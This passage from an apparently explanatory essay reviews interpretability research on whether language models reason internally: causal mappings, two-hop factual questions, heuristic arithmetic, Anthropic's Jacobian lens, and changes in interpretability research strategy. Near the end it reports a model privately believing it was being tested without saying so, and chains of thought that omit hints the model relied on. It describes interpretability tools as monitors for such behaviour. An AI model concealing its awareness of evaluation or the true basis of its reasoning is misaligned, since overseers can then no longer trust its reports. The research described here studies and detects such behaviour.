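One reply is to allow only linear mappings, which take weighted sums of the neurons' activity and so are much less able to do the task themselves. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only at the end of training, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy. This is what one would expect if the mappings were detecting something the model had learned.

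Networks may not always store their variables in linear form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points to small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, but notes that nobody had found a causal variable stored like this in a pre-trained large language model. Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence that some concepts are represented non-linearly. If so, a search for only linear representations could miss real reasoning.

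A linear mapping can also find a variable that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* shows this with a network that makes verbs agree with their subjects. One neuron has the value −1 for a singular subject and +1 for a plural one, and the verb is plural whenever this value is positive. An extra neuron has the value −3 for a masculine subject and +3 for a feminine one, and affects nothing. The mapping replaces the two neurons' values with their sum and their difference (the number neuron's value minus the gender neuron's), which is a 45° rotation apart from a change of scale.

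"The boy" sets the number neuron to −1 and the gender neuron to −3, so the sum is −4 and the difference is 2. "The girl" sets them to −1 and 3, so the sum is 2. If we put the girl's sum into the run for "the boy" and keep the boy's difference, reversing the mapping sets the number neuron to (2 + 2) / 2 = 2, which is positive, so the verb becomes plural. Both subjects are singular, but the swap makes it look as if gender controls the verb. The swap also sets the gender neuron to zero, which never happens when this network runs normally, so checking for unnatural states might catch some such errors.

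Another reply is to test the mapping on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues' proof does not guarantee that a mapping learned from some examples will work on others. But they calculated their scores on held-out examples, so an ordinary held-out test is evidently not enough. A better test would use names and sentence patterns that the mapping was not trained on. One could also penalise complex mappings, much as the description-length formula penalises complex rules. A high IIA is weak evidence unless it is accompanied by at least the score for an untrained network and some measure of the mapping's complexity.

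### Two-step factual questions

Many studies apply these methods to questions that require two facts. A model can complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by recalling that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. It could also have learned a direct link between Dallas and Austin from texts that mention both. The right answer alone does not show which it did.

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) sets out conditions for a fairer test. One example is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which hosted them in 1984, but a model might give that answer simply because Johansson is American. The test is designed to exclude questions whose subject and answer often appear together in training data, as well as questions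 that a model could answer by guessing, without considering the subject.

*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes a study in which excluding questions that allowed a direct shortcut cut performance by nearly a factor of three. Models tended to form an internal representation of the middle fact when they combined the two facts, but not when a question allowed a shortcut. Pan and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent reasoning ability is "illusory". That may be too strong. A subject and answer that often appear together are probably also better known, so the remaining questions could be harder for other reasons.

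In an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested the two steps separately, using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". For the first step, they checked whether the model's internal recall of Stevie Wonder was higher when the prompt mentioned the song than when it mentioned something that points to another person. For the second, they artificially increased this recall and checked whether the model made better use of its stored information about Wonder's mother.

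For some types of question, more than 80% of prompts showed signs of both steps. On average, though, the evidence was substantial only for the first step. Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

A model can fail because it identifies the middle fact too late. A network's layers run in a fixed order, so if a late layer identifies Stevie Wonder, the layers that could have supplied his mother's name have already run. Pan and colleagues describe an experiment in which Biran and colleagues tested this by copying activity from a later layer back into an earlier one and letting the model continue, which corrected some of the wrong answers. This is good evidence that the models could use the middle fact once it was moved to an earlier layer.

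The Dallas example comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by building a more readable substitute for parts of it. The substitute has 30 million "features", which often correspond to recognisable concepts. The team traced which features influenced which others, found a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and then tested this path in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected those for naming a capital. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

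The researchers also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so in this case the model used two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time. The question of which one it "really" used may have no answer. The two paths would conflict on a question about the small city of Dallas, Georgia, because two-step reasoning would lead to Atlanta and the shortcut to Austin.

The swap shows that the Texas step can control the answer, but not how much it normally contributes. The researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual value, a much stronger change than would normally occur in the model. Some swaps needed a larger change than others, mainly those that replaced Texas with something other than an American state. The examples are not typical either. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried,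 and they chose the published cases from those successes.

### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Internal evidence can also reveal methods that are hard to classify as either reasoning or shortcuts. Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models do basic arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They found a fairly small set of neurons that mattered for arithmetic, many of which responded to a simple pattern in the numbers, such as an operand within a certain range, and made answers that fit the pattern more likely. Together these neurons accounted for most of the models' accuracy, although none could do a sum alone.

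Adding two numbers from 0 to 99 shows how this could work. Suppose 20 rules each detect whether the total lies in a particular range of ten (0 to 9, 10 to 19, and so on), and another ten each detect whether it ends in a particular digit. For 36 + 59, one rule supports every answer from 90 to 99 and another supports every answer ending in 5, so only 95 gets support from both. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have done a version of this when it combined rough and exact calculations on the same sum.

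Each of these rules is crude, but the whole set takes longer to describe than the schoolbook method, and it grows quickly as the numbers get larger. Covering numbers up to 999 takes 200 range rules instead of 20, and covering numbers up to 9,999 takes 2,000. The schoolbook method uses the same table of digit sums and the same rule for carrying, however long the numbers are.

By other measures, the narrow rules are simpler. They need fewer sequential steps because they can all run at once, while a carry may have to pass from column to column. They are probably also easier to learn, because each rule improves the network's guesses a little on its own, which partial solutions to parity do not. For example, knowing only the last digit of the total narrows the possible answers from 199 to about 20.

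This fits poorly with Chen and colleagues' definition, which contrasts complex reasoning with simple shortcuts. A large set of heuristics can also work without relying on a spurious correlation, since every rule in the example uses the numbers that determine the answer. A network using such rules would fail on totals outside their range, as the light-switch network did on unusual counts, but not because of a misleading cue.

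Other arithmetic heuristics are clearer shortcuts. Pan and colleagues describe work by Lin and colleagues on models that solve multi-step problems without writing the steps. The models often treated every operation as if the order of the numbers didn't matter, which is true of 9 + 4 but not of 9 − 4. This worked as long as the problems followed a fixed template, which the models relied on as a cue. Performance collapsed when the researchers shuffled the premises.

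### Larger models in 2026

The most extensive recent evidence comes from an Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It covers several Claude models, including Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and introduces the Jacobian lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds the direction in a layer's activity that tends to make the model output that word, immediately or later. It finds this direction by averaging the effects of small changes in that activity over a thousand varied texts. Researchers can then see which words a layer's activity points towards, even if the model never outputs them.

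For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", activity in the model's middle layers pointed towards "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how strongly the activity pointed towards "spider" and towards "ant", then swapped the two amounts, changing nothing else. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, each time replacing the middle concept with a random one of the same type. The model's top answer changed to match the new concept in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

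Sutter and colleagues' objection applies less strongly here because nobody trained the lens to make these swaps succeed. The lens is linear and comes from general text rather than the questions under test. But the direction for "spider" might partly encode "8", in which case the swap would insert a different answer. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the middle concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had the answer.

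In the remaining 30% of cases, the model may have taken a shortcut through a direct link to the answer, or the lens may have captured the concept poorly. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the paper describes it as approximate and incomplete.

Another experiment shows that much of what a probe finds may be irrelevant to the answer. The researchers made a probe for each middle concept by averaging the model's activity over prompts that implied the concept in different ways. They split each probe into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part typically explained 10% to 15% of the probe's variance. On 90 questions, swapping this smaller part changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers stopped it from affecting the lens directions for that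 concept.

A model can also use information for one task but not another. In one test, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal activity. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was about equally visible to the lens in both tasks. Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly all the answers that required naming the language or reasoning about it, but had little effect on continuing the text. A probe for "Spanish" would presumably have succeeded in both tasks, without showing that only one depended on this representation.

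When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, the lens showed 21 becoming prominent first, then 42, and finally the answer, 49. The gap between 21 and 42 was about 8% of the network's depth. Separate interventions showed that the model depended on these values at the same depths, which suggests that it carried out the operations in order. This is compatible with the evidence for heuristics, because a model could use a set of narrow rules to add 4 and 17 and still use the result in the next step.

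*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, an outside assessment on LessWrong, argues that such intermediate results are to be expected, because a model that can work out (3 + 4) × 2 without writing out the steps must store the 7 somewhere. That is a reasonable expectation, but a model could also have memorised the answers to many small sums. The interventions rule out memorisation for the sums tested.

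In another experiment with the lens, the researchers tested whether the same swap would work for several different questions, using countries, months, animals and number words. Replacing France with China, for instance, should change the answers about the capital, the language and the continent. The swaps gave the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the lens may be bad at finding them.

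A newer version may help with the second problem. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that it finds the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably, mostly by discarding noisy parts of the average. They describe this result as preliminary.

### How much of a model researchers can explain

All of these findings concern particular questions or kinds of question. Anthropic's interpretability team had long hoped to break a whole network into understandable parts and explain how they work together. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had moved away from this goal, towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and monitoring current models had become more urgent. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier and explained it in *A Pragmatic Vision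 for Interpretability* (2025).

Cammarata takes a more optimistic view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, arguing that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Many researchers had thought that networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neuron, partly because of a famous neuron in an old image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes most of this mixing to ordinary design flaws. In the old classifier, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but with better design 99% to 100% are.

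If Cammarata is right, it will be much easier to see what a network is doing, but people may still disagree about whether to call it reasoning. The arithmetic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found were already fairly easy to interpret. It was harder to tell how thousands of small contributions add up to an answer, and whether they would still do so for unfamiliar numbers.

Another approach is to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped reveal cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. A similar tool might reveal when a model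 relies on a hint that its chain of thought omits.

The training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, whether or not they are true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods. Even a true description may not show that the model used the information, as with the word "Spanish" in the passage that the model simply continued. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this kind on its models, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.
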